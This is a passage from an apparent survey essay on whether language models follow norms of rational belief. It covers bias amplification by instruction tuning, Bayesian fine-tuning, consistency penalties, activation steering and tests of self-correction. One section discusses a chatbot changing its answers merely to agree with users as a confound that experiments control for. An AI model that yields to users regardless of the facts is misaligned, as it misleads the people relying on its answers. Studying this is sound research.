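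Krestnikov avoids this by listing every wrong answer that his error-writing program could have produced and adding up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …).

For the largest of the four models in the main experiment (86 million parameters), the result depends heavily on the measure. The model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong answer from the text in 87.4% of pairs. The correct answer's share of the probability was 77.6% against that wrong answer alone, but only 59.0% against all the possible wrong answers. On this last measure, the three smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer, with shares between 18.6% and 44.1%. Those low shares do not show a preference for errors, because small models give some probability to answers that never appeared in the text.

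The preference depended on the errors being random. In other corpora, a single false rule produced all the wrong answers to problems of a given type. The correct answers' share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, and nearer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length. He found the same with Wikipedia paragraphs in which he consistently replaced France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a calculation. The correct answers' share was then 55.6% in the model with 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for that.

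He also varied how easily a model could predict the error. In some corpora, the wrong answer was off by an amount that depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern that a model can learn. For models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct answers' share was 43% to 45% with these errors and 54% to 57% with random ones. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that the rule produced. The low share might mean that the models had moved towards the false rule or only that they were less sure of the correct answer, and the saved results don't show which.

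In these experiments, pretraining mostly favoured predictability. Correct answers follow rules, and so do answers from a consistent false rule, but random errors follow none. A model that learns only from text cannot tell which of two consistent systems is true, and it tends to prefer the one that is more common in the text. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairwise comparisons. Pairwise scoring is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

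The 59% doesn't measure coherence either. The correct and wrong answers to a problem are alternatives, so credences in them are coherent if they sum to 1, whether they are 0.59 and 0.41 or 0.5 and 0.5. To test for coherence, Krestnikov would have needed to compare answers to related problems, such as 12 × 7 and 84 ÷ 7. His paper is a single-author preprint, and its current version withdraws three claims made in the first, including that models prefer whichever system has the shorter description. The controls that led him to withdraw them are a reason to trust the remaining claims somewhat more.

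The results matter for the ideal test in two ways. First, because pretraining alone can move a model away from the frequencies in its text, the researcher should also measure each model's totals just before fine-tuning. Second, a model can look consistent because the errors in its text are varied. Suppose that half the text dates a bridge to 1780 and the other half is split among ten other dates. A model that always gave its most probable answer would say 1780 however someone worded the question, because it would be copying the most common date in its text.

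### Adding the training for truth

None of these studies fine-tuned its models for truth. Hase's invented world would suit such training, because each question has one answer that counts as true. A researcher could reward the model for correctly labelling claims about half of the subjects, then repeat the negation check on the other half. In Betz and Richardson's world, the researcher would first have to decide which ranking counts as true.

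She would also have to make sure that the fine-tuning did not directly train the coherence she was testing for. If she rewarded correct labels on both plain and negated claims, the model could become more coherent just by learning that the two labels are always opposite and applying that pattern to new subjects. If she rewarded correct labels on plain claims only, fewer errors on the other subjects would be better evidence that aiming at truth makes a model's beliefs more coherent.

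Pretraining Hase's model took about 24 hours on one graphics card, so a researcher could train the models for such an experiment, on four corpora with different amounts of contradiction, in less than a week. But the result would hold for small models trained only on short sentences in an artificial language. Text of this kind is a poor model of what people write, as Andreas concedes about his own artificial encyclopedia. Finding out whether the same influence exists in a chatbot would require larger models and more natural text.

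## Changing a trained model through fine-tuning, reasoning and correction

Outside researchers cannot change the text that a commercial chatbot learned from, but they can make several copies of a pretrained model, train each copy differently, and compare the results. Because the copies share the same pretraining, any difference between them comes from the later training or from chance.

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* notes that people with more formal education tend to reason more logically, but that researchers can hardly run experiments that vary years of education. The correlation may arise because people who already reason well stay in school longer, and psychologists cannot copy a person to compare the effects of more and less schooling.

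A gain in consistency is stronger evidence that a norm is effective the further the gain extends beyond the training. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, and all the claims are about bridges. If the totals move closer to 1 only for those bridges, the model has memorised answers. If they also do so for other bridges, but only with the same wording, it has learned a format. If they also do so for claims about chemistry, and the model starts to obey the conjunction rule, which was not part of the training, the training has changed something more general.

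### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of instructions paired with suitable responses. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on three biases.

- The decoy effect: a shopper chooses between a cheap phone and a better, dearer one. The experimenter then adds a third phone that is worse than one of the two in every respect, and the shopper becomes more likely to choose the phone that beats it.
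- The certainty effect: many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The first choice is the second with both chances cut to a quarter, so this pattern breaks the independence rule.
- Belief bias: people judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, but it sounds better than the same argument about invented things called zints and thades.

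The score is the change in how often a model picks a particular answer when the biasing feature is present. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the change is in the same direction as the human bias. The table gives the scores before and after tuning. GPT-3's tuned version, text-davinci-003, had also learned from human feedback.

| Bias | GPT-3 | T5 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 to 0.67 | 0.09 to 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
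| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 to 0.21 | −0.03 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 to 0.65 | 0.03 to 0.39 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| Decoy favouring the dearer product | −0.15 to −0.02 | 0.02 to −0.18 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper product | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.20 | −0.05 to −0.03 |

The certainty effect and belief bias grew in all three model families, while the results for the decoy effect were mixed. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies human-like biases. This conclusion is at odds with the expectation that fine-tuning makes a model more rational. According to Hofweber and colleagues, later training can make a model subject to norms of rationality, so a norm might begin to apply to a model at the same stage of training that makes the model conform to it less.

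However, a low score before tuning doesn't mean that a model was following the norm. A model that called every argument valid would score 0 for belief bias, because the conclusions would make no difference to its answers. Human-like errors also became more common in earlier models as they got better at the tasks, and something similar may have happened here. Some of the difference may also come from the method, because Itzhak and colleagues read the pretrained models' answers from the probabilities of a fixed list of replies but let the tuned models write their answers freely.

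### Swapping the instruction data

Tuning might create these biases, or it might bring out tendencies that the model already had. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used what they call cross-tuning to separate these possibilities. Developers had tuned OLMo-7B on Tulu-2, an instruction dataset of conversations, and T5-11B on Flan, an instruction dataset covering over 1,000 kinds of language task. The researchers tuned the pretrained version of each model on each dataset. They repeated this with three random seeds, which determine chance details of training such as the order of the examples, and so produced 12 tuned models.

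Each model then got a list of 32 bias scores, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' tests. The lists should be similar among models tuned on the same data if instruction data creates biases, and among models with the same base if pretraining does.

The silhouette score measured how well each grouping separated the models. For each model, it is the difference between the average distance to models in the other group and the average distance to the other models in its own group, divided by the larger of the two averages. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means the groups are not separated. Grouping the models by pretrained base scored 0.104, and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, little better than the 0.014 for random groups.

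So the base mattered more, but 0.104 is still close to 0. On average, two models with the same base were about 11% closer together than two with different bases, while sharing instruction data brought models about 4% closer. Instruction data also had some effect. When Itzhak and colleagues compared the models on thousands of individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, both groupings beat chance, at 0.066 for the base and 0.034 for the data.

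They found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that others had tuned on Tulu-2 or on a set of ChatGPT conversations. This second comparison is useful because Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are far more alike in design than OLMo and T5, which differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text. Even so, neither comparison isolates the effect of the pretraining text.

The scores for OLMo and T5 suggest how the two stages may combine. OLMo's score for belief bias on valid arguments fell from 0.04 before tuning to −0.32 afterwards. Itzhak and colleagues count this as a decrease in bias. But under the norm, a conclusion's believability should make no difference, and after tuning it made a large difference to OLMo's answers, in the opposite direction from its effect on people. T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most models based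 on OLMo kept negative scores on this bias and the certainty effect, and most based on T5 kept positive ones. So tuning brought out a large bias in both models, but its direction depended mostly on the base model.

The experiment is a limited test of norms because neither dataset was meant to train truthfulness alone, let alone coherence, and because the grouping can only detect differences between the datasets. If both datasets had halved every bias in every model, models tuned on the same data would have been no closer together than before, and the silhouette score would not have reflected the improvement. The experiment therefore shows that one general set of instructions affects a model's biases about as much as another, but not what training aimed at a norm would do.

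### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow Bayes' rule, which is a norm about responding to evidence rather than about coherence at a single time. Hofweber and colleagues hesitate to apply such norms to language models because it is unclear what a model's evidence is, but it is clear enough in this experiment.

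A model plays a travel agent for a simulated customer. In each of five rounds, it is given three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and is then told which one the customer prefers. There are 624 possible customers, each with a fixed set of preferences that the model is never shown directly.

Because there are only 624 possible sets of preferences, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by giving each set the same probability. Suppose the customer picks a short, expensive flight, and only 208 of the sets would lead to that choice. The probability of each of those sets rises from 1/624 to 1/208, and the probability of each of the others falls to 0. The program then recommends the flight with the highest expected value for the customer. After five rounds it was right 81% of the time.

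Before Qiu and colleagues trained them, the three models were right only 37% or 38% of the time, barely better than picking at random, and they hardly improved after the first round. Prompting models to reason step by step did not help much, nor did giving them 30 rounds. People who played the travel agent improved over the rounds but also fell well short of the program.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of each model in two ways. Some copies learned from a teacher that always recommended the flight the customer wanted. Others learned from the Bayesian program, whose guesses were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations in the final round, including on two tasks the models had not trained on.

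| Model and task | Before | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, flights | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Gemma 2 9B, hotels | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 9B, shopping | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B, flights | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Llama 3 8B, hotels | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B, shopping | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flights | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hotels | 36 | 48 | 59 |
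| Qwen 2.5 7B, shopping | 43 | 66 | 69 |

Training on the Bayesian program's guesses improved the models more than training on the correct answers, although more of the guesses were wrong. In the first round, the customer's choice depends on preferences the customer has not yet revealed, so a model trained on that choice is partly learning from noise. The program's guess depends only on what the customer has revealed so far. Training only on correct answers still helped a good deal, moving the models part of the way towards the norm.

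The gain extended beyond the trained format to the shopping task, which used real products with written descriptions and was too complicated for anyone to write an exact Bayesian program for it. Qiu and colleagues also had the customer ask questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" Models trained on Bayesian guesses answered more accurately than the other copies, although their training had only involved recommending flights. A program that chose flights from the models' stated ratings generally did better than the models' own recommendations, so the ratings and recommendations were not fully consistent.

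In all of these tasks, the model has to infer somebody's tastes from a series of choices. A model could do well by learning to weigh all the earlier choices instead of just the last one, which is what Bayes' rule requires here. But nobody tested whether the trained models also got better at, for example, judging how likely a disease is after a positive test, or whether their credences in a claim and its negation came closer to adding up to 1.

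### Whether the taught model acts on its beliefs

Two models can give the same recommendations for different reasons. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside Qiu and colleagues' models, mainly Gemma, to see whether the answers were based on anything like a belief about the customer.

The researchers first trained probes to read the Bayesian program's current beliefs from a model's activations. The probes worked best on the copy trained on Bayesian guesses, less well on the copy trained on correct answers, and very poorly on the original. Because a probe can find information that a model never uses, the researchers then altered the activations to see how this affected the recommendations.

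For each preference, such as a liking for low prices, researchers averaged the model's activations across the 500 conversations with the strongest evidence for it. They mixed this average into the activations of another conversation, as if the model believed that this customer also liked low prices. If the model's recommendation depends on that belief, it should change in exactly the cases where the new belief would change the program's recommendation. A model whose answers never changed would score 0.5 on this test.

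The copy taught by the program scored 0.77 and the copy taught with correct answers scored 0.52. Adding a random pattern of the same size barely changed the answers, so the content of the belief mattered and not just the disturbance. Feeding each model's decoded beliefs into the program's formula for choosing a flight raised agreement with the program from 0.84 to 0.86 for the first copy, and from 0.69 to 0.78 for the second. The second copy's activations therefore held information about the customer that its recommendations did not use.

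This is better evidence than a coherence score, because it connects the answers to an internal state that plays part of the role of a belief. It doesn't show guidance in the demanding sense, which requires some grasp of the norm itself. The probes found estimates of what a customer likes, but a system can respond to an estimate without representing any rule about how to respond, as a thermostat can with temperature. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. They examined only the flight task, so we don't know whether the same internal states explain the gains on hotels and shopping.

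### Rewarding consistency

Qiu and colleagues needed a program that could compute the best answer. No such program exists for most questions, but a developer can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other.

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for training language models to be consistent, points out that ordinary training scores one output at a time and so does not check whether several outputs are consistent with each other. It lists ways to add this check. A developer can subtract a penalty for inconsistency from the usual score, allow only model settings that satisfy a consistency constraint, or find the nearest consistent set of probabilities and train the model towards it. For example, if a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation, the nearest consistent pair, in straight-line distance, is 0.6 and 0.4.

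*Revealed Rationality* proposes a penalty based on Dutch books, equal to the largest profit a bettor could guarantee herself per dollar staked. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. The bettor stakes 50 cents against each. If the claim is true, she loses 15 cents on the first bet and wins 25 on the second. If it is false, she wins 35 and loses 25. She gains 10 cents either way, so the penalty is 0.1. A developer can calculate the penalty without knowing whether the claim is true, so she can generate as many training questions as she likes.

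The same feature lets a model satisfy the penalty with inaccurate credences. A credence of 0.05 in an obviously true claim and 0.95 in its negation also brings the penalty to zero. *Revealed Rationality* states that the penalty can only supplement other training. Joyce argues for coherence from the aim of accuracy, but a model trained on this penalty alone would become coherent without having that aim. The penalty would influence the model's answers, though on Hofweber and colleagues' account no norm of rationality would yet apply to them.

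Developers could also reward calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.7 are true. A calibrated model can still be incoherent. Suppose that half of a set of claims are each 70% likely to be true and the other half 30% likely. A model gives them credences of 0.7 and 0.3, and gives 0.5 to anything that contains the word "not". Half of the negations are true, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But its credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.2 or 0.8, when coherence requires them to add up to 1.

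Rewarding accuracy by the Brier score works better. The dominance argument shows that any incoherent pair of credences scores worse than some coherent pair, so a model that is still incoherent can always get a higher reward. *Revealed Rationality* describes a result that fits this reasoning. Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on the outcomes of forecast events, and the model then did better on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, which the training had not targeted.

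That is close to the experiment that Hofweber and colleagues' argument requires, in which a model is trained only for truth and its coherence is measured. But better forecasts are closer to the truth, and credences close to the truth are close to coherent ones, even if nothing in the model compares them with one another. A researcher could test whether training had done more than improve accuracy by checking whether the model's forecasts also became more consistent on questions where they were no more accurate than before.

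*Revealed Rationality* also reports that Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced a different kind of inconsistency by training against it. A coherent forecaster's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she is 60% confident of rain and knows that the evening forecast will leave her at either 80% or 50%, she must think 50% twice as likely as 80%, since (80 + 50 + 50)/3 = 60. Models broke this rule, and fine-tuning them on a measure of their own inconsistency brought them closer to following it. That training may not have helped with other rules, such as the one for negation, since Paleka and colleagues' program enforced one check without reliably improving results on others.

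Training can also make a model less consistent, even on subjects it was not trained on. The models that gave incompatible answers in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* had been trained on narrow material such as insecure code, but the questions were about other subjects. For three of these models, the researchers rewrote the training answers to include fuller reasoning, but this did not fully restore the original model's consistency. Changing the tone of the answers was not enough either, and the researchers have not identified which part of the fine-tuning causes the damage.

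### Steering a model away from a bias

A researcher can also change how a model computes its answers without further training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, did this with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They wrote pairs of prompts about the same mental shortcut, one recommending it, for instance by calling past examples reliable guides, and the other warning against it. They averaged the model's activations for each version, took the difference between the two averages as the direction of the bias, and subtracted some of it from the model's activations while it answered new questions.

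They report that this cut the bias score by 26% to 32%, depending on the kind of bias. In their controls, however, subtracting a random direction also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A random direction contains no information about any norm, so most of the reduction probably came from disturbing the model. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others, but for the same reason this is weak evidence of a general improvement in rationality. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a random pattern did almost nothing.

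When Huang and colleagues used steering to reduce Qwen's biases in judgment, such as anchoring, its scores on 25 tests of general ability also fell, by 19 percentage points on average. Llama's fell by less than one point. They chose the layer and strength of the steering for each model from 93 combinations, scored on 100 questions per family of biases, so part of the reported reduction in bias may be luck.

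Probe results can easily be misleading. At an earlier stage of the study, Huang and colleagues compared prompts that might cause a bias with prompts that had an added instruction to think carefully. A probe told the two apart more than 99% of the time, but it was detecting the added instruction, so they redesigned the prompts to have the same structure in both versions.

### Reasoning before answering

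Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them apply a rule explicitly. This reasoning could make the answers within one conversation agree, since later steps can draw on earlier ones. Answers in separate conversations will agree only if the model reaches matching conclusions without seeing what it wrote before.

Step-by-step reasoning can make a model's separate choices consistent when each problem has an answer the model can calculate. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models chose between gambles. With step-by-step reasoning, the models almost always chose the gamble with the highest expected value. Without it, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. A model that calculates expected values will choose an 80% chance of $4,000 (worth $3,200) over a certain $3,000,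 and a 20% chance of $4,000 (worth $800) over a 25% chance of $3,000 (worth $750). These two choices satisfy the independence rule even if the model makes them in separate conversations and never compares them.

Maximising expected money is only one way to be consistent. A cautious person who takes the $3,000 option both times also satisfies the rule. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses the broader standard of four axioms, which include transitivity and independence and leave open how much risk a chooser accepts. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Tak and colleagues (2026) found that models often violated these axioms, but those that used more tokens for reasoning complied substantially better.

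Reasoning helps less when the model has to supply some of the numbers itself. In Potash's test, where related questions came in separate conversations, models that reasoned longer were not more coherent. When he reworded a question for a single model, answers that followed more reasoning were also no more coherent than the others. More careful arithmetic does not remove this kind of disagreement, because two chains of reasoning can both be flawless and still reach conflicting answers if one takes "usually" to mean 70% and the other takes it to mean 85%.

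Access to tools may help for the same reason that calculation does. *From Prompts to Posteriors* finds that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs during a conversation, but concludes that current models could handle complex updates with suitable tools. A program would then apply the rule, and the model would need to recognise when to use the program and what to enter.

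In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, either at the start or at the end of the conversation.

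Both models nearly always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery. By Bayes' rule, the person who performed surgery is then certainly the doctor. For example, if the man's prior chance of being the doctor is 0.9 and 60% of doctors perform surgery, the result is (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0) = 1. When Claude gave its figures for surgery first, it answered 100% in all 210 conversations. When it gave them last, its typical answer was 95%, which was inconsistent with those figures.

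Claude's answers were more consistent when the premise was already in the text. Order affected people less in the same task. Similarly, subjects in the health survey broke the conjunction rule less often if they had first estimated how many of the men were over 55. In both cases, an earlier answer makes the relation between the estimates easier to see. For a model, there is also the more mundane explanation that writers rarely state "0% of nurses" and then treat a surgeon as possibly a nurse.

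### Applying a rule and condemning it

Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects endorsed rules and then broke them, whereas Vitali and Banaji found nearly the reverse in two models. The models mostly reasoned about the doctor and the nurse much as Bayes' rule requires, taking into account that more surgeons are men. In other experiments, they condemned the competence and morality of an imaginary person who had reasoned the same way. People do this too, but to a lesser extent.

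The two responses do not strictly contradict each other. Someone can think that a surgeon is more likely to be a man and also that a person who says so is being tactless. A low rating for competence is harder to defend, since the person's reasoning was sound. The mismatch may arise because one question draws on what a model has learned about calculating probabilities, and the other on what it has learned about how people react to remarks about men and women. Fine-tuning on human approval could strengthen both without making them consistent.

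This matters for any test that asks a model which norms it accepts. Saying that Bayes' rule is correct, applying it, and judging somebody else's use of it are separate behaviours, and a model that succeeds at one may fail at the others. Both models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Showing a model its own contradiction

A person who learns that her choices conflict with a rule she has adopted often changes them. An experimenter can easily set up the same situation for a model by quoting two of its answers and pointing out that they cannot both be true. But if a chatbot then changes its answers, it may do so only because it tends to agree with users.

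The experimenter therefore has to challenge consistent answers as well. She collects 100 contradictory pairs of answers and 100 consistent pairs, and responds to every pair with "These two answers conflict. Would you like to change either?" The table shows three possible results, with invented figures.

| Contradictory pairs changed | Consistent pairs changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | The model yields to any complaint |
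| 80 | 10 | The model responds to the contradiction |
| 10 | 10 | The model mostly keeps its answers |

She could not tell from the first column alone whether a model was responding to contradictions or just yielding. The consistent pairs serve as a baseline, as the opposite rules did in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. The difference between the columns estimates the effect of the contradiction itself.

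She should also look at which answers the model changes. Suppose it said "yes" both when asked whether a bridge dates from before 1800 and when asked whether it dates from 1800 or later. Switching either answer would remove the contradiction, but switching both would create a new one. If the model usually keeps the true answer and changes the false one, that suggests some sensitivity to the facts as well as to consistency. Because the complaint tells the model that something is wrong, she could test whether it can find the contradiction without help by asking a neutral question, such as whether the two answers fit together.

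General warnings are a weaker form of correction, and their effects vary. Huang and colleagues found that prompts meant to counter bias made models' choices depend much less on the order of the options. On judgment questions, such as those on anchoring, similar prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4%. A warning that past examples can mislead may push a model away from a sensible estimate as well as a biased one, because it doesn't specify which answer to give.

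Even a model that passes the test with consistent pairs has corrected itself in only one conversation. It can repeat the same contradiction in the next conversation unless it has a record of the first. The doctors in Tversky and Kahneman's study could at least remember their mistake. To make a correction last, developers would have to train the model on its revised answers, much as Betz and Richardson trained small models on the consequences of their own beliefs. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that models can in some cases learn to check and correct their own output. After such training, a researcher could test whether the correction carries over to other subjects by starting a new conversation on a different one, without mentioning contradictions.
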